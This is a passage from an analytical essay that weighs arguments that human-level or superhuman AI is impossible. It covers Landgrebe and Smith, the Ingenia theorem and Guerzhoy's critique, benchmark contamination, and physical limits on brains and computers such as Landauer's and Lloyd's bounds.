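Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical arguments that AGI is possible. One relies on theorems that George Cybenko and a team led by Kurt Hornik published in 1989. The theorems show that an artificial neural network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. According to this argument, if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network should be able to produce it.

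Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. They add that the theorems cover a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas new kinds of situation keep arising in the world, and that there may be no stable function to approximate.

They are right about training, and these theorems are not evidence that engineers can build AGI. The point about stability is weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on two days, but by the second day they have had another day of experience. Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent allows for this because the agent's next action depends on its whole history, so its behaviour can change while the rule connecting history to action stays fixed. Similarly, a language model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, but each reply depends on what came earlier.

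The other argument comes from physics. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a simple computing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, now called the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*, which states that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he introduced a universal quantum computer that could. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle simulate a brain.

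Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture and that, even if it is true, it doesn't tell anyone how to obtain the simulation. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time $t$ according to

$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar},$$

where $H$ represents the system's energy and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. To use this formula for a brain, someone would have to specify $H$ and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, along with everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings. Nobody can measure all that.

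This is a good reply to anyone who treats the principle as a recipe. It also narrows their claim considerably. They say explicitly that they don't regard a complex system's dynamics as uncomputable once known. The obstacle they describe limits what people can find out, not what a computer could do.

They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it still couldn't forecast an open environment. Human-level AI doesn't require this ability, since a human life is also a single path and people can't forecast an open environment either. An exact simulation of a mathematician's brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would do mathematics as well as the mathematician does, and so would be human-level AI by any ordinary definition.

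### Does AGI need a model of the brain?

The premise that engineers must emulate the brain is probably the weakest of the five. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, concentrates on it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), his review of the book. He notes that most AI researchers want a system that gets similar results to a person, by whatever means. An emulation would also have to copy a particular person's brain, since there is no generic one, while an AGI only needs abilities somewhere within the human range. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

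Landgrebe and Smith count a trained network as an implicit mathematical model, one that nobody wrote down. AlphaZero's network therefore had to model a good deal about chess, but nothing about Kasparov's brain. Natural selection produced the brain without a model of anything.

A defender could reply that general intelligence is unlike chess because nobody can write down what counts as success. But the same lack of good tests limits Ashby's amplifier, and modelling the brain isn't obviously the only way to overcome it.

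Rapaport also objects to the word "impossible". Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility of this kind, but they offer no comparable proof. They show at most that no *known* mathematical method can model complex systems well enough. To rule out new methods, they argue that finding one would take a more far-reaching advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

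He also notes that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. By that definition, the fourth premise is automatically true, but the fifth requires a proof that the brain is such a system. Landgrebe and Smith take their account of complex systems from a textbook by Stefan Thurner and two colleagues, which describes these systems as algorithmic and rejects the view that they are incomprehensible.

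Rapaport also disputes how accurate a model has to be. According to him, the book requires self-driving cars to be as reliable as mathematical proof, and warns that any approximation of a complex system will drift exponentially from reality. He replies that human drivers are far from perfect, and that what matters is whether there are fewer serious accidents.

The drift is also less of a problem for a machine that acts in the world than for a forecast that is never updated, because the machine keeps receiving new observations. Someone crossing a crowded station can't predict where everybody will be in five minutes, so they look again every second or so and adjust their path. Weather forecasters likewise start each new forecast from fresh measurements.

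In 2023 Rapaport thought that language models only seemed to understand, and that an AGI would also need other methods, such as programmed common sense. His objections don't depend on the success of any particular kind of AI.

### People also learn from the past

Like machines, people learn from a limited sample of past events, and the world then changes. Landgrebe and Smith, who raise this difficulty for machines, reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what they mean by intelligence.

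That describes the ability but gives no reason why only a brain could have it. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they must accept that some physical mechanism in the brain produces it. If that mechanism relies on an accurate model of a changing world, then such models can exist in physical form, and the brain can acquire one without anyone writing it down. If the mechanism works without an accurate model, a machine might too. In either case, Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why neurons can do this and computers can't.

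It is also doubtful that people act without preparation. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then spends many years learning. Even so, people often handle new situations badly. Before 2008, many banks valued mortgages using data from decades when American house prices had rarely fallen nationwide. When prices did fall nationwide, the losses helped cause a worldwide financial crisis.

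Rapaport thinks imperfect models may be necessary as well as sufficient. He draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that every model leaves out most of the world, and that a mind that tried to consider everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

### Benchmarks and the results of 2026

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems, are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from real software projects. The best systems were scoring close to 80% when OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce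 some of the official solutions from memory.

The memorised solutions are a good reason to distrust the scores. The flawed tests, however, make models look worse than they are, because they reject correct answers. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to avoid leaked solutions, leading models scored about 23%, whereas comparable models scored over 70% on the old test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new test's longer and harder tasks explain part of the difference. The 23% figure is also old for this field, as it dates from the test's release in 2025.

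They give further examples of how scores can mislead. When researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess what it was, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the question. Companies also privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. These are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people start aiming for it. Landgrebe and Smith say that such failures weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are no evidence that it is impossible.

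They also predict that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. Unsolved problems in mathematics are an excellent test of this, because their answers don't exist yet and so can't have been leaked. The prediction is false for mathematics. An AI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances several months before their paper appeared, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in the month after the paper.

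Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics doesn't change. A theorem proved in 1859 is still true, whereas people holding a conversation or running a business have to deal with changing circumstances. Proofs don't show whether a machine could run a company, but this answer is hard to reconcile with their claim that no one can adequately sample what human intelligence produces. The mathematical literature is a product of human intelligence, and models trained partly on a sample of it have gone beyond anything in it.

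The weaknesses of current models don't support the argument much either. The best models still get easy questions about pictures wrong, but non-ergodicity can't be the reason, because a picture doesn't change.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues instead imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who is trying to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples at will, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

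To make the task precise, they write each situation $s$ as a string of $n$ binary digits and each behaviour as a shorter or longer string of fixed length. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation $s$. Ingenia has enough memory for a program of at most $K$ bits. The problem, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program $A$ within this limit that satisfies

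$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction on the right is the chance of guessing a human-like behaviour. Ingenia has to beat that chance by only a small margin $\varepsilon(n)$, and the learning method has to succeed with only a small probability $\delta(n)$. Both can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$.

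The standard is very low. Suppose two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If each situation is 100 digits long and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are $1/n^2$, a program that succeeds 25.01% of the time is good enough, and the method has to find such a program only once in 10,000 attempts.

According to the *Ingenia theorem*, AI-by-Learning is still intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. For $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ needs about $10^{30}$, which would take a computer 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Real engineers have worse data than Ingenia and aim much higher, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineers' task must be at least as hard.

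### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a *reduction*. It shows that anyone with a fast way to solve AI-by-Learning could also quickly solve *Perfect-vs-Chance*, a problem that computer scientists already believe is intractable.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives a number $k$ and can draw examples, each a string of $n$ binary digits with a label of 0 or 1. One of two things is certain to be true. Either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always gives the right label, or no program of that size is right more often than

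$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{c}}},$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For long strings, this is practically the same as guessing. The solver has to decide which of the two is true.

Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. The solver can treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set $K = k$, and run Ingenia's method many times. The solver then tests each resulting program on new examples and keeps the best one. If a perfect program exists, the method will sometimes find one that clearly beats guessing. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, the chance that 50,000 runs all fail is less than 1%. If no program of the permitted size beats guessing, no run can produce one. The solver can therefore use the best program's score to tell the two cases apart. Every step is fast, so if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, AI-by-Learning can't have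 one either.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast solution to it would give fast solutions to every problem whose answers are easy to check. His proof uses random choices, so concluding that Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution requires assuming that even fast methods with access to randomness can't solve all such problems. This assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P is not equal to NP. Most computer scientists believe both, but nobody has proved either, and *Respect the P v NP Problem* says that there is no viable approach to settling the question. The Ingenia theorem is therefore conditional on an unproven assumption.

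In the hard cases in Hirahara's paper, a suitable rule adds up certain digits of the string and checks whether the total is odd or even. Hirahara notes that finding a rule that fits the examples is easy with standard algebra. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also work.

Such a rule takes only about $n$ bits to write down, one per digit to record whether to include it. The limit on program size must therefore be below about $n$ bits, the length of a single situation. With slightly more memory, Ingenia could solve these cases easily. Today's networks have up to trillions of parameters and are far longer than any text they take in at once, so the hard cases behind the theorem are very different from the ones engineers face. Some data are probably too hard even for large programs, but the evidence for this comes from assumptions in cryptography, and Hirahara describes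 a fundamental obstacle to proving it by NP-hardness.

### Which data the proof covers

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a more basic problem. The proof uses one symbol, $\mathcal{D}$, for two different things. In the description of Ingenia's task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which may be unrelated to human behaviour.

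The reduction works only if Ingenia's method can learn from *every* distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn all of them, but leaves open whether human behaviour is among those that can't be learned. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples.

To show how much this matters, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, although a neural network did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

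He compares the mistake to a familiar one about logic puzzles. Suppose the puzzle is to decide whether any guest list satisfies a set of conditions such as "Ann is coming or Bob isn't". This problem is NP-hard if the conditions can be any length, but there is a fast method if each condition mentions at most two guests. One therefore has to examine a particular set of conditions to show that it is hard.

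Human behaviour is highly structured, too. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people seldom write random strings of letters. A learning method can use this structure by favouring some patterns from the start, a preference researchers call its *inductive bias*. Image-recognition networks, for instance, are built on the assumption that the same shape can appear anywhere in a picture.

Guerzhoy says that a repaired proof would need an unlearnable part of human behaviour that is interesting in itself. Encryption shows why unlearnability alone is not enough. People can follow any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, and no machine could learn to predict the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret key. But no other person could predict it either, so this would not show that machines fall short of people. Guerzhoy doesn't claim the opposite of the theorem,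 and agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

His objection is correct, so the proof does not show that human-like AI is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by giving perfect data and a low standard, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the proof also makes the task much harder by requiring the method to work on any data at all.

The best defence of the proof is that it considers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, not completely arbitrary data. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and its first author, Iris van Rooij, treat this restriction as significant. The restriction is natural if human thought is itself an efficient computation. But Guerzhoy replies that it still allows huge numbers of distributions that no group of people would ever produce, such as behaviour generated by a cryptographic function.

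Van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated the conclusion in 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, and that any system built in the near future can only be a "decoy" that resembles a mind without being one. They don't address Guerzhoy's objection in the main text. His reply appeared the same year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem.

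### Children, evolution and language models

The theorem places no restriction on the learning method, so it should apply to whatever method children use. Children learn to speak and behave like the people around them within a few years, which would take astonishing luck if learning human behaviour were intractable for every method. The obvious explanation is that they are born with brains that suit the task. But that is an inductive bias, and Ingenia is also free to use a method with a good inductive bias.

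One could reply that a suitable brain is itself intractable to produce. Guerzhoy (2026) considers a similar claim in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. But physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either the standard assumption about NP is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. The observation selection effect means that nobody can completely rule out such luck, but an argument against AGI that depends on it is much less persuasive than a mathematical proof.

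Language models are a more direct test, because their basic training closely resembles Ingenia's task. The situation is the text so far, and the behaviour is the next word a person wrote. On text they have never seen, these models predict the next word far better than chance, which is all the theorem's standard requires. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail to capture human behaviour even approximately, and that the apparent progress of these systems can't scale up to situations of human complexity.

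The theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations get longer without limit, so success at any particular length doesn't contradict it. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that the task is infeasible at the lengths people deal with. NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists.

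Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that careful tests will keep revealing differences between how AI systems and people behave. That prediction has held up well, as the models' mistakes on easy questions show. But the paper uses "human(-like or -level)" cognition to cover both behaving like a person and being as capable as one, and a system can do the second without the first. A machine that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would exceed human ability in mathematics without behaving like a human mathematician.

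### Systems that the arguments don't cover

If Landgrebe and Smith were right, no program would ever match the general abilities of a crow, let alone a person. That would be an important limit on computers, but it wouldn't support the ceiling claim. On their view, the brain is a physical system that arose without anyone modelling it, so a more capable brain could arise the same way. The argument also wouldn't rule out machines that surpass people in one field after another without emulating a person, as long as they fell short of general intelligence.

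If the Ingenia theorem did apply to human behaviour, engineers couldn't feasibly train a program to act like a person from examples of what people do. Van Rooij and colleagues would then be right that the current approach can't be on an inevitable path to AGI. But they grant that human-level machines may be possible in principle, and the theorem concerns only programs that must match human behaviour. AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, so even a sound version of the theorem would not have limited how well it could play.

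## Physical limits on brains and on computers

According to the ceiling claim, the brain is already close to the best that matter can do, so even if human-level machines are possible, nobody may ever build one much better than a person. Neuroscience gives some support to a limited version of this claim. Brains can't keep getting larger and faster, and Hofman (2014) argues in *Evolution of the human brain* that ours has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence.

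### Why brains don't keep growing

According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so doubling the neurons in a human brain would raise its power use from 20 watts to 40. A person uses about 100 watts in all, so they would need a fifth more food, or about 410 kilocalories a day. People today could get that from four bananas, but it could be too much for an ape that already spends most of the day looking for food.

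Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel concluded from a model of foraging that our ancestors had to trade body size against number of neurons. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* questions their model because it estimates food intake from ten primate species that eat mostly plants and leaves out the meat and fat in early human diets. Hofman doesn't think energy is the tightest limit either. He cites calculations by Peter Cochrane and colleagues that heat and energy supply alone probably wouldn't limit the human brain's growth until it reached ten times its present size.

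A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which walking upright keeps narrow. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn made this argument famous in 1960. In 2012, Holly Dunsworth and colleagues replied that the mother's energy supply, rather than her pelvis, determines when pregnancy ends. Hofman doubts that birth sets the limit on brain size, because primates with larger brains do more of their brain growth after birth. A human newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, and Caesarean sections now bypass the pelvis.

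In a larger brain, signals also have further to travel along axons, the fibres that carry them between neurons. Thicker axons are faster, but the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the energy. Thicker axons also take up more space. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski considered what it would take for the two halves of a growing brain to stay equally well connected and communicate as quickly as before. The bundle of axons between them would have to thicken so much that it pushed the halves too far apart for the change to help.

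Wiring is probably the most serious problem. If every one of $n$ units has its own line to every other, the number of lines is

$$n(n-1),$$

so 1,000 units need 999,000 lines and 2,000 units need almost four million. Real brains avoid this by leaving most of the lines out. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, compared brain scans of 14 primate species whose brains differed in size by a factor of 350. The larger brains had fewer long-range connections for their size, and signals had to pass through more areas on the way. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, suspects that large brains divide into many specialised areas mainly to cope with this shortage of connections, which would mean that the divisions are not in themselves a sign of intelligence.

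Hofman extended the trend to hypothetical primates with larger brains. In this projection, the cortex and its wiring take up a growing share of the brain. The remaining parts reach their greatest volume when the brain is about 3,500 cubic centimetres, and have no room left at 8,750. He takes 3,500, about two and a half times today's human average, as the size at which a brain's processing capacity peaks. Cochrane's group used a different model and estimated that the best size is about twice today's, and that the present brain performs 20% to 30% below the optimum.

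So even these estimates leave the human brain some room to improve. They are also uncertain, because the volume of the parts outside the cortex is only an indirect measure of how well a brain processes information, and because the trend may not be smooth. For example, Ardesch and colleagues cite figures that put long-range wiring at 40% to 41% of the brain in both chimpanzees and humans, although a human brain is about three times as large.

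Smaller neurons would shorten the wiring, but noise limits how small they can be. Neurons produce signals using ion channels, tiny valves that let charged atoms through the cell membrane, and heat makes each valve open and shut at random. These random openings average out in a thick axon, but a single one can set off a false signal in a very thin axon. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become impossibly noisy at diameters of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* cites a lower limit, 80 to 100 nanometres, while *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* finds that axons more than 500 nanometres wide are reliable. *The effect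 of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* points out that very small neurons also run short of space for mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy.

### Limits that a machine doesn't share

A different design can avoid some of these limits even in biology. In most mammals, species with larger brains have larger neurons, but the neuroscientist Jon Kaas found in 2007 that neuron size hardly increases with brain size in primates. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

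The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth observes that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, although their brains look nothing alike. Scientific American suggests that evolution may therefore have arrived at an optimal blueprint. But all these animals build their circuits from neurons, so the comparison could at most identify the best way to arrange neurons. Unlike evolution, engineers can replace these parts, which are half a billion years old.

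A computer gets its energy from a power station, and its size isn't limited by having to fit through a birth canal. Its parts can take turns on shared lines, so it doesn't need a separate wire for every pair. The fastest axons take 1 to 5 milliseconds to cross the cortex, and in that time light in an optical fibre travels 200 to 1,000 kilometres. A machine the size of a small country could therefore send signals from end to end about as quickly as a brain does. Noise also affects transistors, because a single stray atom changes how a small enough transistor behaves, but engineers can switch to other materials or add circuits that correct errors.

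### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Some limits apply to every physical system. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. Two possible starting states now lead to the same result. The basic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere else, in the random motion of nearby molecules. That motion is heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that erasing one bit can turn into heat at a temperature $T$:

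$$E = k_B T \ln 2,$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero, this comes to

$$1.38\times10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3\times10^{-21} \text{ joules.}$$

The brain's 20 watts would therefore pay for about $7\times10^{21}$ erasures a second.

Common estimates of the brain's computing rate, $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second, are between 70,000 and seven million times lower than the physical limit at 20 watts. The real gap is probably smaller, because one operation on a pair of long numbers can erase many bits. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count each release or binding of a signalling molecule at a synapse as an operation, which gives about $10^{19}$ a second and reduces the gap to a factor of 700. Ma and Guo's estimate that the brain reaches 79% of the maximum possible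 efficiency must be based on another way of counting. By most ways of counting, though, a physical system could compute far more with 20 watts than the brain does.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid erasing any. Logical operations therefore don't all have to use this much energy, contrary to von Neumann's guess. The operation NOT, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, loses no information because the output reveals the input. The operation AND does lose information, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A *Toffoli gate* can compute AND without this loss. It has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again undoes the change. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation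 with reversible steps like these.

Every real machine has to erase some information, because it makes errors and has to get rid of them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) adds that a machine can seem to beat the limit if somebody keeps giving it blank memory, but preparing that memory takes energy too. Cooling the machine doesn't help on Earth either. Erasing a bit at 3 degrees above absolute zero takes about a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat out to room temperature.

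### The energy efficiency of brains and AI chips

Takahashi and Hayashi describe the brain as orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI. The size of this advantage depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing rate. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, or $1.4\times10^{12}$ operations per joule. A brain that computes at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 20 watts performs $5\times10^{13}$ operations per joule, 35 times as many as the chip. At $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, the brain is 3,500 times as efficient, but at $10^{13}$, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the chip is nearly three times as efficient as the brain.

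Brains and computers can be compared by the energy they use to learn, without estimating the brain's computing rate. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in thirty years. Training Kimi K2 took about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which would use about 1,500 megawatt-hours on H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is nearly 300 times as much energy as the brain uses in thirty years, and the model still can't do everything a thirty-year-old can. But its developers had to train it only once and can run as many copies as they have chips for, while each new person has to learn from the beginning.

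A large power supply can more than make up for poor efficiency. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 50 million times as much power as a brain. Even if it were 3,500 times less efficient, it could do about 14,000 times as much computing.

### The fastest possible kilogram

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated in 2000 how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if nothing but the laws of physics held it back. To perform an operation, some part of the computer has to change from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change. For a system with average energy $E$ it is

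$$\Delta t = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The most operations per second is therefore $2E/\pi\hbar$. Dividing the energy among many parts that work in parallel doesn't alter the total, because each part then runs more slowly. By Einstein's formula $E = mc^2$, one kilogram contains $9\times10^{16}$ joules, which gives

$$\frac{2 \times 9\times10^{16}}{\pi \times 1.05\times10^{-34}} \approx 5.4\times10^{50} \text{ operations per second.}$$

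No machine that anyone could build would come close to this limit. In an ordinary computer, almost all of this energy is in the mass of its atoms, and releasing it would turn the computer into something like a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd calculates that the computer's memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Somebody would have to control every particle in it while shielding it from outside disturbance. The computer would also have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations to avoid overheating, and even then it would need $4\times10^{26}$ watts to remove its errors, about the power output of the Sun.

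Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform at most about $10^{40}$ operations a second, which is still far out of reach. If each operation erased a single bit at room temperature, the computer would give off about $3\times10^{19}$ watts, over 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it would have to compute almost entirely with reversible steps. Getting data in and out would also be slow, since reading $10^{23}$ bits at a trillion a second takes more than 3,000 years.

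These figures rule out the strongest version of the ceiling claim, that physics allows nothing faster than a brain. They don't show how much of the enormous gap between brains and the physical limits engineers could close.

### Counting the operations of living matter

In 2025 the physicist Philip Kurian used similar physics to estimate how much computing all life on Earth has done. Lloyd and Reilly tried to verify his results and got very different ones. They count each useful making or breaking of a chemical bond as one operation. Photosynthesis captures $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ watts, and dividing that by the energy of a typical bond gives $10^{33}$ to $10^{35}$ operations a second for all living things. Over four billion years, the total is $10^{50}$ to $10^{52}$. Kurian's lower bound is about ten billion times smaller, because he counted only certain flashes of light in the protein fibres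 of cells. His upper bound, which assumes that life computes with its entire mass-energy, is at least a hundred million times larger.

| System | What counts as an operation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Arithmetic on an equivalent computer | $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Human brain | Signalling molecules released or bound | $10^{19}$ |
| All the world's computers | Logical operations | $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ |
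| 20 watts at Landauer's limit | Bits erased | $7\times10^{21}$ |
| All life on Earth | Chemical bonds made or broken | $10^{33}$ to $10^{35}$ |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter | Changes of state | $10^{40}$ |
| A kilogram turned entirely into energy | Changes of state | $5\times10^{50}$ |

Lloyd's exploding kilogram could match the total for the whole history of life in 20 seconds or less. But the table also shows that such totals reveal little about intelligence. Lloyd and Reilly put one human body at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations a second, about the same as all the world's computers together. (That range fits the body's full 100 watts, but they assume that only 1% to 10% of the power goes into these reactions, which would give less than $10^{21}$.) At most a few per cent of the operations take place in the brain's signalling, and those in the liver, for example, don't contribute to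 thought. *Life's Energy and Information* similarly warns that any such estimate depends on what counts as processing a bit.

Lloyd and Reilly nevertheless suggest that it is too soon to expect AI to be as sophisticated as living things, because evolution involved far more chemical reactions than the $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ bits of text used to train a language model. But chemical reactions and bits of training data are different quantities. Nearly all the reactions kept organisms alive without adding any information to their genomes, and whatever information evolution did accumulate about building brains had to fit into genomes of a few billion bits.

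### The advantages of digital systems

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., Google DeepMind, June 2026) considers how far AI could go beyond human level. It sets a high bar for superintelligence, requiring a machine to outperform tens of thousands of well-organised experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

One argument that the brain's complexity doesn't limit artificial systems rests largely on what digital systems can do and brains can't. More or faster chips can speed up a program's thinking, but nobody can speed up a neuron much. Language models already take in several books in seconds and can memorise large parts of the internet. People can also move a program to better hardware, but they can't move a mind out of the brain it grew in.

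Exact copying may be computers' greatest advantage over brains. A surgeon with fifteen years of training can pass on only what she can explain or demonstrate, whereas a copy of an AI system has everything the original has learned. Operators can make thousands of copies, pause them and restart them. Copies can also learn from one another directly. If each of a thousand copies practises a different task, a program can average the parameter changes calculated for each during training and apply the result to them all.

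Brains may still have some advantages over computers. Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue hardware, which is more like the brain than digital chips are, could be more energy-efficient in principle. They also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication may have helped people by forcing us to form deep models of the world and of one another. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of raw data may never need to form such models.

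Still, they judge it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. They estimate that chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, that spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together these come to

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11,$$

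which they round down to a tenfold increase a year. If that continued for ten years, developers could run more than eight billion copies for every one they run today. Even if no single system ever became smarter than a person, organisations of millions of them might be.

But spending can't keep growing like that for ten years. If it started at $100 billion a year, it would reach about $950 trillion, roughly eight times what the world economy now produces. Genewein and colleagues allow for this, and calculate that better chips and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that now costs a billion dollars would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

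It is less certain that large numbers would make up for a lack of individual ability. A million copies can search a million documents at once, but they can't speed up a task in which each step depends on the one before. They also tend to make the same mistakes because they are the same system. Genewein and colleagues leave open which kinds of problem groups can solve. Their judgement about a plateau is reasonable, but it depends more on current trends and the advantages of copying than on any proof.

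### Power, chips and data

The same report lists obstacles that could stop AI long before the laws of physics do. Developers may run short of electricity, chips or sites for data centres. Faster processors don't help much if data reaches them too slowly from memory or from other chips. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers will use up the supply of high-quality human text later this decade. They think simulations and AI-generated data might replace it, as self-play did for AlphaZero, but training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse.

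Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Steadily improving computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems could do the research, their operators might add that many researchers by running more copies, but someone would still have to build the chips and run the experiments.

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of Genewein and colleagues' report, proposes a deeper obstacle called the *abstraction barrier*. Current models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, could arrive at general relativity. They are probably right, but almost every person who has ever lived would fail the same test. If the barrier is real, it may keep machines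 from matching the greatest scientists but not from reaching ordinary human ability. It would also be a limit on learning from text, whereas a machine with instruments could learn from the world directly.

These obstacles are unrelated to how good the human brain is. If the money ran out while machines were still worse than people, or after they had become much better, the cause would be economic in both cases.

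### Limits on any intelligence

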